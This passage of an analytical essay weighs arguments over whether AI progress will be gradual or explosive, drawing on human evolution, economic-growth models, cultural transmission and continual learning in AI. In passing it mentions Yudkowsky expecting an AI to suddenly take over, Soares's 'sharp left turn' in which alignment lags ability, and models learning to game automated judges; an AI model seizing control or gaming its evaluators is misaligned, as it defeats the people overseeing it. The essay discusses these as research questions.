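Ngo's second explanation, at 45 percent, is that culture would have been useful but selection didn't favour it. Language needs a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. This explanation best fits Christiano's argument. Ngo has doubts about it because other kinds of helpful behaviour have overcome similar obstacles, perhaps by starting among relatives. The third, at 15 percent, is that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without other advanced abilities. If the first or third explanation is right, even a developer who selects for usefulness throughout could see sudden gains once the other abilities are in place.

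On his second question, Ngo points out that researchers can miss important ideas for a long time. The field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the networks' limits. If computing power keeps growing in the meantime, a neglected idea may cause a bigger jump when somebody uses it. Developers also can't always train for the abilities they want, so they may have to train an AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope other skills follow. That would make AI training more like evolution than Christiano assumes.

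A commenter said that Ngo's numbers seem to give Christiano's argument only a 15 percent chance, because the argument needs a yes to both questions. But multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the questions are independent, and Ngo thinks they are closely connected. He also said he had changed his mind only slightly about takeoff. The exchange was by then a reply to a reply to a piece of evidence for an argument, and at each stage he was less sure that it still addressed the right question.

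Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, thinks the first question is beside the point. Simple changes must have existed, he says, or humans wouldn't have evolved. He thinks the target of selection is what matters, and that developers would still select for usefulness even if they were as clumsy as natural selection. Suppose a physicist learns some abstract algebra to understand general relativity. Her training in physics lets her learn it fast, so a graph would show a sudden jump in her skill in algebra but not in physics. The jump occurs because she hadn't been trying to learn algebra before, not because she had overlooked it.

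Ngo proposed a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a civilisation. Shah expects much smoother progress than in human evolution, provided the breeders can reward early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking progress would be about as abrupt as it was in human evolution.

### Smooth inputs and sudden effects

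In a long written exchange about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky agreed that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for general ability. But he thinks the human case is still evidence about how minds work. Selection for making handaxes and outwitting other people produced brains that could eventually build a nuclear plant, even though no ancestor had ever needed one. Since only a modest number of genetic changes separate us from chimpanzees, he concludes that some small changes to a mind must give it abilities in many fields at once.

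Yudkowsky also argues that similar technology need not have similar effects. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes didn't fly 80 percent as well as their first successful aeroplane. A chimpanzee has at least 95 percent of what he calls our "brain tech", but nowhere near 10 percent of our effect on the world. An AI could likewise contain nearly all the ideas in its successor but lack the ability that makes the successor important.

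These examples show that small changes can have sudden effects, but not how often that happens, and examples are easy to find on both sides. Christiano points to chess programs and ships, which improved gradually, while Yudkowsky points to AlphaGo, the Go program that broke the earlier trend. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the comparison with chimpanzees deserves little weight, and complains that Yudkowsky keeps returning to it after advising people to reason about causes instead.

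That verdict seems right about timing. Human evolution is evidence that small changes can open up many abilities, but Christiano gives a good reason why we can't infer from it whether developers will build useful intermediate systems first. Since 2021, AI has become widely useful through a series of such systems. This fits his expectation better than a jump straight from toy systems to superhuman ones, although Yudkowsky could answer that the decisive change is still to come.

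Smooth progress can also be explosive. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so this would be extremely fast growth by historical standards, with each doubling taking less time than the last. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is mostly about whether people would see an explosion coming. Yudkowsky mainly expects economic growth to stay ordinary until an AI suddenly takes over. If Christiano is right, the comparison with chimpanzees is a much weaker argument for a sudden jump, but an intelligence explosion remains possible.

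### Could chimpanzees have copied us?

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson attributed the size of the human lead mainly to how the original improvement spread, rather than to how good it was. When early humans acquired a useful change in their brains, chimpanzees couldn't get it from them, because genes rarely pass between species, so the change could spread only as humans themselves spread. Within human societies, however, people copy their neighbours' tools and ideas, so whoever has an invention first usually gains only a limited lead. Hanson asked what would stop the same thing from happening with AI.

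His point fits AI development in late 2026 fairly well. Developers learn from published research, from one another's products and from staff who change jobs. The best models whose weights anyone can download are only months behind the best models on sale. The true gap is wider because the leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, but a lead of months is still very different from a barrier that has lasted for millions of years.

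How well copying limits a leader's advantage depends on how fast the leader improves. Suppose a rival is always six months behind. The rival has about 71 percent of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every year, but less than 2 percent if it doubles every month. A delay that hardly matters today could therefore become decisive during an intelligence explosion, unless copying speeds up as well.

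Yudkowsky replied that AIs might share improvements with one another, but people couldn't use them, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. Leaks between companies may keep one AI project from leaving the others behind, but humans may still end up in roughly the position of the chimpanzees.

Leaks also wouldn't slow down AI as a whole. If the collective-brain theory is right, they should usually speed it up, because they let every developer build on what the others have found.

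## Did capability explode once humans began to accumulate knowledge?

Humans are the only general-purpose minds known to have accumulated knowledge without levelling off, so their history is the most direct test of whether accumulation leads to an explosion. Nobody knows how much people knew 20,000 years ago, but rough population estimates exist. Population is a fair guide to ability for most of history, because better ways of getting food usually increased the number of people and left each of them about as poor as before. In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) compiled population estimates going back a million years.

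| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time at that rate | Growth over a 70-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BC (hunting and gathering) | under 0.00073% | over 95,000 years | under 0.05% |
| 10,000 BC–year 1 (farming, later writing) | 0.037% | 1,900 years | 2.6% |
| Year 1–1600 | 0.073% | 950 years | 5% |
| 1800–1850 (early industry) | 0.58% | 120 years | 50% |
| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years | fourfold |

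The human population grew from about 1 million in 300,000 BC to only 4 million in 10,000 BC. Our species spent at least 190,000 years as hunter-gatherers with hardly any growth. In an essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, the economist David Roodman dates modern language to 40,000 or 50,000 years ago. Even on that view, about 30,000 years passed between language and farming, so rapid growth didn't begin soon after humans started to accumulate knowledge.

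By evolutionary standards, human capability exploded. People went from stone tools to spacecraft in the 12,000 years since farming began, which is about 480 generations and little time for natural selection. On a historical timescale, growth clearly sped up, but each stage lasted centuries or millennia.

Before the industrial era, growth was so slow that hardly anyone could have noticed it. A farmer who lived to 70 in the centuries before year 1 would have seen the world's population grow by less than 3 percent, and one bad harvest could shrink her own village by more than that. Doubling times became shorter than a lifetime only in the industrial era. An intelligence explosion has to be fast for the people living through it, so human history before 1800 isn't an example of one. The last two centuries are at most a mild case.

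### Three growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) describes this history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. It uses estimates of world output over two million years, though the early figures are really population estimates, since people then lived near subsistence. Hanson's preferred fit has three growth modes, and he adds the growth of animal brains as a possible forerunner.

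| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

In this model, total growth can accelerate even though each mode grows at a constant rate. Suppose farming produces 1,000 units and doubles every 900 years, while industry produces 1 unit and doubles every 15. At first the total grows at a rate that would double it in about 850 years. Industry catches up with farming after about 150 years, and soon afterward the total doubles about every 15 years. A long record of acceleration therefore doesn't prove that the feedback exponent φ was above 1 in any one process.

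Hanson's simplest explanation for a new growth mode is that it can't start until the economy reaches a certain size or density. He also looked for things that were already growing at industrial speed before industry dominated the economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy still took about a century to double. He sees this as a weak hint that modern growth depends on networks of specialists who share what they find.

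If the next growth mode brings a similar speed-up, world output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a mode might well appear within a century. But his forecast extrapolates from three ratios, and the first compares the size of brains with the size of an economy.

The doubling time for industry is also uncertain. Hanson got 15 years instead of 6.3 when he simply added the modes together. His preferred fit treats the world of 2000 as still partway through a slow change to industrial growth, with output doubling roughly every 15 years and growth due to speed up. But the next doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

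### Do better searchers explain the speed-ups?

In June 2008 Hanson used this history to test Yudkowsky's argument that an invention such as sex or science occasionally improves the searcher itself, after which "everything proceeds faster from there". In their exchange, which the two later reprinted, Hanson reasoned that if this were true, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture. Cells and sex should have brought smaller jumps in biology, as should writing and science in human history. Other inventions should have mattered even less.

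Hanson found a different pattern, in which the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised the growth rate by a similar factor. Writing appeared in the farming era, but few people could write and what they wrote did little to improve farming, so it is more plausible that farming led to writing than the reverse. He thinks farming began when people had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guesses that industry needed networks of specialists, which only a large and dense economy could support.

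Fossil evidence doesn't support Yudkowsky's argument much either. Hanson used a list of five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of the five changed how evolution searches. He admitted that the record is too poor for a strong test.

Yudkowsky replied that it hadn't occurred to him to count farming as a major innovation. He thought it affected the search indirectly. It increased the population, though poor food may have made people think slightly worse, and it eventually led to cities, where people invented writing. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change in the searcher to cause a speed-up if past changes hadn't caused the past speed-ups.

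In a fuller answer in November, Yudkowsky argued that output and population can both fail to reflect a faster search, as in his example of the wolves. A better weapon is a new design, but it may reduce the population. A new machine may cut a factory's costs by 30 percent without raising its profits, because competitors buy the machine too and the savings go to customers.

Biologists have the same difficulty with "progress" in evolution. Yudkowsky borrows the biologist George Williams's example of the liver fluke, which passes through a snail and a blade of grass on its way into a sheep. Its life cycle is far more complex than a frog's, yet few people would call the fluke more advanced. Yudkowsky also can't say whether the invention of sex should have led to more new species or fewer. He adds that a series of growth modes describes what happened but not why.

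Hanson responded by complaining that Yudkowsky's abstractions had no clear connection to the historical record. He couldn't see how Yudkowsky could be very confident in them without other data to connect them to.

Hanson's test is weaker than it looks, because the data are worst for the transition that mattered most to Yudkowsky. To estimate the human speed-up, Hanson has to compare brain growth with world output, which his own paper says aren't directly comparable. But Yudkowsky's defence also weakens his own case. If output and population can't be used to measure how fast people were searching, he can't use them to show that improving the searcher speeds up the search. He can still compare human designers directly with natural selection, but that comparison is evidence only about speed.

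### More people, more ideas

Kremer offers a cause for the acceleration that needs no change in the human brain. His simplest model has three parts:

- Land is limited, so with given technology, more people means less income for each.
- Population grows when income is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Technology therefore determines how many people can live.
- Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once somebody has made it. A population twice as large therefore improves technology twice as fast, in percentage terms.

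Together these give

growth rate of population = g/(1 − α) × population

where g is each person's research productivity and 1 − α is land's share of output. Because the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, φ is 2 and each doubling takes half as long as the last.

In two of the data sets that Kremer tried, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. By that rule, the population should have grown by about 0.45 percent a year in 1800, when it was 900 million, and by about 1.5 percent a year in 1960, when it was 3 billion. The actual rates were 0.58 and 2.0 percent, so the rule is roughly right across a large range of population sizes.

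If Kremer is right, history accelerated because the number of minds grew, and the minds themselves didn't need to improve. Yudkowsky's argument for runaway growth relies on minds that redesign themselves, but Kremer's loop could produce runaway growth without any change in how minds are designed.

Kremer also looked for a natural experiment, because any two things that rise over time will appear related. When the ice age ended around 10,000 BC, rising seas largely cut off the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. The larger regions presumably started with more people, so in his model they should have advanced faster.

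By 1500, five regions ranked in technology in the same order as their initial populations. The Old World, with 84 million square kilometres of land, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second, with cities, farming and elaborate calendars but only about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Mainland Australia was third, with about 0.03 people per square kilometre, who lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania lacked even some of the mainland's tools, such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On Flinders Island, which covers only 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that the chance of this ranking would be 1 in 120 if technology had nothing to do with initial population.

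That figure overstates the evidence. A larger landmass also tends to have more plant and animal species that people can domesticate, so size could have helped even if the number of inventors didn't matter. The model also ranks the landmasses better than it predicts their population densities. When Kremer adjusts it to match the Old World, it gives the Americas only about a sixth of their estimated density. Still, the order is what one would expect if knowledge grows faster where more people contribute to it, and it fits Henrich's account of how Tasmania lost its bone tools.

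### One accelerating curve?

*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) fits a similar curve to world output since 10,000 BC. Over that time, output rose from about $1.6 billion to $74 trillion a year in constant dollars. In the model, the growth rate rises with output to the power 0.55, and random shocks represent events such as plagues and wars. That makes φ about 1.55, so each doubling tends to take about two thirds as long as the last.

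The shocks can shift the timing by thousands of years. Roodman simulated twenty alternative histories from the same starting point. Output exploded by 3000 BC in one, and in others it still hadn't by AD 5000. Starting from the actual economy of 2019, the model reaches infinite output in a median year of 2047. Roodman reads this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, not as a literal prediction.

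He also shows that such growth follows easily from standard economics. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. Each input rises from two units to six, and output rises ninefold to 36. Economists usually get steady growth from their models by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate, regardless of output.

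Roodman's model also predicts some important periods poorly. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulated futures. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the earlier data. Since 1990 it has been surprisingly low. The Industrial Revolution and the slower growth of recent decades therefore both look like more than random variation around a smooth curve.

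### How much can the early data bear?

Any claim about the shape of growth before 1500 depends on numbers that are partly guesswork. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also found very little support in archaeological data sets for the idea that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. He thinks a single change around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well.

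A modest error in the population estimate for year 1 can remove the acceleration in the middle of the record. With Kremer's estimate of 170 million people, population doubled about every 1,850 years before year 1 and about every 1,130 years between then and 1500. If the true number was 255 million, 50% higher, the doubling times are about 1,670 years before and 2,040 years after, so growth slowed. An error of that size is quite possible, since another data set that Kremer used has about 300 million people in year 1.

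Christiano defended continuous acceleration in a comment on Garfinkel's essay. He accepted that the estimates for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them also removes some of the main evidence against acceleration, since growth in that period was slower than the smooth curve implies. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, where the data are better, and he thinks a series of three steady rates fits that period terribly. Such a series also has more adjustable numbers, which makes a good fit less impressive. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

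None of these errors is large enough to explain away the overall speed-up from hunting to industry. Nobody can tell from the data whether growth sped up smoothly or in a few jumps. Hanson's jumps lead to a forecast at least as startling as Roodman's smooth curve does, so the choice between them matters less for the future than whether growth sped up only once, as in Garfinkel's account. If it did, for reasons peculiar to the Industrial Revolution, history gives much less reason to expect another speed-up.

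### Why the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. Women had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half in the late 2010s. In Kremer's fuller model, the feedback between population and technology eventually causes this decline. Population can't respond instantly to better technology, so incomes slowly rise, and above a certain income people choose to have fewer children. The economist Oded Galor, whose account Roodman follows, argues that advanced technology makes education more valuable, so parents invest more in each child and have fewer children.

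Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* dates the break to about 1880. Until then more ideas had led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. After that, richer societies had fewer children, and since about 1900 growth has been roughly constant. (The world's population went on speeding up until the 1960s, as the change took time to spread.)

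New ideas have also become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated how much research it has taken to raise American productivity since 1930. Roodman reports that their figures give β = 3.1 in the research equation used earlier. If adding researchers leads to no duplication, a country whose technology has doubled needs nearly nine times (2^3.1) as much research to keep improving at the same percentage rate. For technology to improve by 1 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 3.1 percent a year. The American population grew by only 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s, so population growth alone can't supply the researchers needed.

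Some economists doubt that productivity, the output people get from given amounts of labour and capital, has grown exponentially even in modern times. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that it rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, the first doubling takes 50 years and the second takes 100. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that the yearly gain became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930, which looks more like Hanson's jumps than a smooth curve. Total output can still grow faster than productivity, because the amounts of labour and capital can also grow.

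### Would AI restart the loop?

Rising output no longer brings more people, but it could pay for more AI systems. Coefficient Giving argues that if AI can replace people in both production and research, the old feedback loop can resume with AI systems in place of the extra people. According to Noahpinion, the growth theorist Chad Jones thinks slowing population growth will constrain long-run economic growth and that AI scientists are the only way to avoid this.

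Roodman's model shows why this link matters so much. In the model, growth runs away if the strengths with which each input feeds back through output add up to more than 1. In his illustrative example, labour, capital and skills contribute 0.3 each, and technology would contribute 1 if every dollar of research bought the same improvement. But ideas are getting harder to find. Roodman recalculates Bloom's estimate of β for a model in which research runs on money and gets 4.0, which cuts technology's contribution to 0.25.

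Leaving out two small adjustments, the total is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 1.15. So growth can keep accelerating even though ideas are becoming much harder to find, because a richer world can fund far more research. If higher output no longer leads to more people, labour drops out of the sum, the total falls to 0.85, and growth settles at a steady rate. AI labour bought with the extra output would restore the 0.3.

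The margin is thin, however. On these numbers, the total passes 1 only if AI takes over more than half of labour's contribution. Unlike Tadepalli's model, the calculation also assumes that plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work.

If the loop did restart, it could run much faster than before. Even in the 1960s, the population took more than 30 years to double, and a new person takes about two decades to become a useful researcher. A trained AI can be copied as soon as a computer is available to run it, so the pace would depend largely on how fast people and machines could build chips and power plants. Hanson noted that computer hardware had long been doubling every one to two years. An economy that doubled every two years would grow much more slowly than he forecast, but it would still grow about a millionfold in forty years.

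Software can improve without waiting for new factories, so a feedback loop within AI research might run even faster. Bloom's figures cover the whole American economy, and returns to AI research could be better or worse.

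## Does AI training already pass on what it learns?

Human growth sped up after people began to pass on what individuals had learned. If AI systems still lose most of what they learn, they may have a similar jump ahead of them. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that they have no such jump ahead, because AI training never had the problem that culture solved for humans, which was losing most of what each individual learned.

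He was answering Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI. Soares predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly broaden to many fields and its alignment (how well its goals match what its developers intended) doesn't keep up. Like Yudkowsky, Soares bases part of his case on human history. Only the prediction about abilities matters for an intelligence explosion.

Pope explains the human jump as the release of an overhang. Like Yudkowsky, he starts from the idea that animals lose what they have learned when they die, while culture let humans keep it. He thinks our ancestors' brains were improving smoothly, and that the leap came because humans stopped losing nearly everything those brains had learned.

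### Counting updates

Pope estimates the size of the overhang by counting updates, the small changes by which a learner improves. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection makes one update to the gene pool in that time. Even if only 1 in 10,000 of the brain's updates reached shared knowledge, there would be more than 100,000 of them for each update to the gene pool, so culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

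The calculation treats one generation of selection and one update in a brain as equal. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, because the brain is the better learner. But one generation of selection tests every animal in the population and can shift many genes at once, while many of a brain's updates record where somebody left a cup, or something everyone else in the village already knows. If one generation of selection is worth 1,000 of the brain updates that survive, the advantage falls from about 120,000 to about 120.

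The number also fits early human history badly. If culture had moved 120,000 times as fast as evolution, the 190,000 years or so that our species spent as hunter-gatherers would contain as much progress as 23 billion years of evolution, which is longer than the universe has existed. Yet the population hardly grew. Either people at first passed on far less than a ten-thousandth of what they learned, or each update they passed on was worth much less than Pope assumes. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that culture eventually became much faster than genetic change, which the record supports.

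### Why AI has less to release

In AI development, a training run corresponds to a lifetime's learning, and the developers' search for better designs and settings corresponds to evolution. Brains updated billions of times for each step of evolution, and offspring inherited almost none of those updates. Developers put much of their computing into one large run and keep the resulting weights. Pope cites OpenAI's GPT-4 report, in which the company says it could predict some of the model's performance from test models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. He doubts that the tuning for GPT-4 used as much computing in total as the final run.

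A new model usually starts from random weights, which seems similar to the loss of knowledge when a human generation dies. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much computing as the one before, so there is little earlier training to reuse. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier ones together used only 11 percent as much as the newest (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + …). Reusing all of that work would be like making the new run 11 percent longer. If each model uses only twice as much as the last, perfect reuse would double the effective computing, a larger gain but still far below a factor of 100,000.

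Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers needn't worry that their cars will explode for the same reason. Likewise, he says, if we know why human abilities jumped and that cause is missing from AI development, we shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI at all.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, and describes two ways it could happen. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress could speed up sharply around the time they contribute more than humans do. Or AIs could seek out new training data. To get better at bioengineering, for example, an AI might gather and analyse biological data in a very quick cycle. Pope expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly put to use a learning process many thousands of times faster than the one before it.

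Pope argues against the idea that AI must repeat the human jump because it, too, will one day start to accumulate what it learns. This leaves much of Yudkowsky's argument intact, and Pope himself stresses something close to its fifth premise, that humans have never been able to redesign their own brains.

### Did animals have a free lunch in front of them?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. They inherit useful microbes, chemical signals and altered surroundings such as beaver dams, and some imitate their parents.

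Kulveit relies most on imitation. About 10 percent of the neurons in two regions of a monkey's cortex respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. He takes these "mirror neurons" as a sign that monkeys already had the means to copy a lot of behaviour. If they did, and if passing on more learning would have brought huge gains, it is odd that only humans got those gains.

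Pope answers that the animals' channels were saturated, meaning they carried about as much as they could. A saturated channel gives each generation the same head start, so it doesn't make knowledge grow from one generation to the next. Human culture could carry an ever larger stock of knowledge, so the speed of brains began to affect how fast that stock grew.

The leaky-stock model and the research on animal traditions both support Pope here, but neither explains why only humans got past the point where other animals level off. Kulveit also denies that animals were already transmitting all they could. He thinks they didn't transmit more because the extra learning wasn't worth it.

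Forecasts for AI depend on how humans got ahead. If they did it by gradually widening the channel for passing on knowledge, AI developers already have a wide one. Kulveit suggests that the cause may have been closer to new software, with symbolic language as the obvious candidate. He compares it to a modem, which immediately increased the flow of data over telephone wires that could always carry far more than a voice call used. Teaching apes sign language would also give them a better way to use the brains they have. If one such trick made the difference in our ancestors, AI might be missing a trick too, and could improve abruptly on finding it.

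Pope later said that he considers the overhang necessary but not sufficient for the human jump. Kulveit complained that this version is easier to defend but less informative about AI. He has a point, because if the jump also required other, unknown conditions, nobody can be sure that AI has already met them all.

### How much evidence is left?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the step from human history to AI in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argues that the human jump would still be relevant even if we could explain it completely. If civilisation had instead taken millions of years of gradual progress, people would reasonably expect AI to be more gradual too, so the history we actually have must be some evidence that AI will be less gradual. Even in the carmaker example, he thinks we would learn something about how far to trust carmakers if a firm that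 used landmines as hubcaps had come to dominate the market.

Pope replied that an observation supports a theory only if it would have been less likely had the theory been false. He thinks the human jump was almost certain to happen once culture got going, whether or not minds in general tend to make such jumps. In that case, the human jump is not evidence of a general tendency.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such a tendency exists. If the human jump was certain with or without it, as Pope says, the chance stays at 20 percent. If the jump was certain with the tendency but only 50 percent likely without it, the chance rises to 33 percent. Kulveit's doubts about the cause are a reason to prefer something like the second calculation, which makes human history weak evidence for the tendency.

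Pope's conditions for a repeat of the human jump require the fast and slow processes to differ by a factor of billions. Mowshowitz also asks why the gap must be so large, since a faster process with a smaller advantage could still take over. He thinks Pope's two routes to fast takeoff closely resemble what humans did. He compares AIs that improve AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out data to people who write textbooks for their children. Pope finds this resemblance weak for research and moderate for data.

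Mowshowitz and Pope disagree less about speed than they seem to in their exchange. Mowshowitz expects AI to go from helping with research to vast superintelligence within a few years at most, and asks whether that is sharp enough. Pope answers that "sharp left turn" means more than a fast takeoff because it includes the failure of alignment. That difference doesn't matter to the question of an intelligence explosion, and the speed depends on how much AI adds to research rather than on what happened to our ancestors.

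### Copying is only one ingredient

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks Pope explained only one of three ingredients of progress. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), he lists them as generating and sharing new ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. He wrote that language models had the first, but that as of January 2025 no public model had all three "to any significant degree".

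Byrnes's example of all three is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. Nobody brings them new information, yet they come out knowing more mathematics. They can do this because they can tell, usually without an outside check, whether an idea makes sense. He calls this ability discernment.

Some AI systems have learned in narrow fields where their results can be checked automatically. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could get better at chess by playing against itself because the rules determined the result of every game. In formal mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean checks whether every step of a proof follows. But no such program exists for economics, military strategy or running a business.

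Pope agrees that a system must be better at judging its outputs than at producing them. It can then generate many attempts, keep the best and train on those. A calculation shows how much the result depends on the accuracy of the judging. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 30 percent of the time and, after training, reproduces the mix of right and wrong answers it was trained on.

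| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accepts all right answers and a fifth of wrong ones | 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| Accepts half of right answers and four fifths of wrong ones | 30% | 21% | 14% | 9% |

High transmission fidelity is useful only if something removes the errors. A judge that accepts every answer adds nothing, because the model learns to give the answers it already gave. A fairly good judge soon produces a nearly perfect model. A judge that accepts persuasive mistakes over correct answers makes the model worse in every round, even though the model retains everything it was taught.

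Pope expects most real judges to work well at first and then fail, as the model learns to produce answers that score highly without being good. Byrnes thinks this underrates human discernment, which can improve. People who spend years on mathematics get better at telling which ideas are promising, and a scientific community removes refuted ideas from its textbooks before the next generation reads them.

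Pope had suggested that AIs might advance rapidly by gathering new data. Byrnes considers it "complete nonsense" to measure an AI's progress by counting its experiments and training runs. He says progress needs data but is driven and directed by discernment, which determines which experiments are worth doing and what they mean. Some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and published papers contain useful results that nobody has analysed properly. Evolution works without any understanding, but only where it can fail an enormous number of times.

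Byrnes imagines a critic who argues that the fields without outside checks, such as moral philosophy and economics, are the ones that make little progress. He accepts that there is some truth in this. If the critic is largely right, human discernment is weaker than Byrnes believes, and AI may not need much of it to match us.

Byrnes's view also suggests how AI could still jump in ability. In an earlier comment on Pope's essay, he proposed that someone might get a general AI to learn reliably by itself. AlphaZero, one of the first systems of its type, became superhuman within days. To show what ordinary training lacks, he compared two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. You could read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or you could follow whatever looks promising, reread the confusing parts and stop to think.

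Another commenter agreed that the second way is much better for a person, but saw no reason to expect AI to acquire it suddenly. Developers already have crude versions of self-directed learning, and these could improve gradually, like everything else. On this view, any large algorithmic discovery could cause a fast takeoff, not just one in self-directed learning. The disagreement is empirical, so it helps to look at what AI systems now keep.

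### What remains after a session

Continual learning is an AI system's lasting improvement from its own experience after its main training. In 2023 Kulveit proposed an easy test for it, which was to explain something new to GPT-4, open a new chat and check whether the model had retained the information. It hadn't, because using a model doesn't change its weights. The user's words go into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, and a new chat starts with an empty window.

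In late 2026, the weights of deployed models still generally stay fixed during use. Simply training a model on its latest experience often damages abilities it already has. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. The harness, the software around the model, saves notes to a file and later puts the relevant ones back into the context. When a long session fills the context window, the model writes a summary and continues from that.

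A system like this can pass Kulveit's test for a single fact. It can also share the fact easily, since any number of sessions can read the same file. But later sessions get only what the model wrote down, and repeated summaries lose detail. If each summary keeps 90 percent of the useful details in the previous one, about 35 percent survive ten summaries, compared with about 90 percent if each keeps 99 percent.

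Models also have to use their notes sensibly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes leaving an irrelevant note about apples in a model's memory. Claude, Anthropic's model, ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up. The essay says that newer models handle memory better and predicts that this kind of note-taking will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

AI systems have so far shown modest learning at best on benchmarks. *Continual Learning Bench* gives them sequences of related tasks in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. The tasks in a sequence share some hidden regularity, such as an opponent's habits, which a system can discover only by remembering earlier tasks. The benchmark measures the gain from experience separately from a model's initial ability, so a model that scores 40 without memory and 55 with it has learned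 more than one that goes from 70 to 72. Agents often read too much into what they had just seen. According to *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, leaving earlier material in the context worked better than dedicated memory products.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports a similar result from July. The research group had AI systems play the complex board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, and saw little evidence that they learned from their mistakes. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), published in October, tested eleven versions of leading models on long series of office-style assignments in which later tasks build on earlier ones. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the harness could keep whatever it had saved. The paper concludes that continual learning remains a key challenge for current harnesses.

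These tests don't cover models that companies released in November or have not released, and the same models might do better with a better harness. Still, the results fall some way short of what people at Anthropic had hoped for. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that continual learning may be "not as difficult as it seems", and an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, as predicting that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

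When a session ends, most of what an AI loses is knowledge that nobody can put into a short note. In an interview for Doom Debates, *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly* (March 2026), Byrnes gave the example of packing groceries. Someone who packs bags every day gets a feel for what goes where but can't write much of it down. An AI that did the job for a year with fixed weights would have a year of notes but wouldn't develop that feel.

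Byrnes thinks this limits science as well. He grants that a language model might come up with a new mathematical concept, but he doubts that it could spend months exploring the concept and building others on it with all of this knowledge in the context window and none in the weights. He imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new training data. Humanity started from a similar position, invented science and built a hundred-trillion-dollar economy, but he expects that the models wouldn't keep building new knowledge in the same way.

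### What the next model inherits

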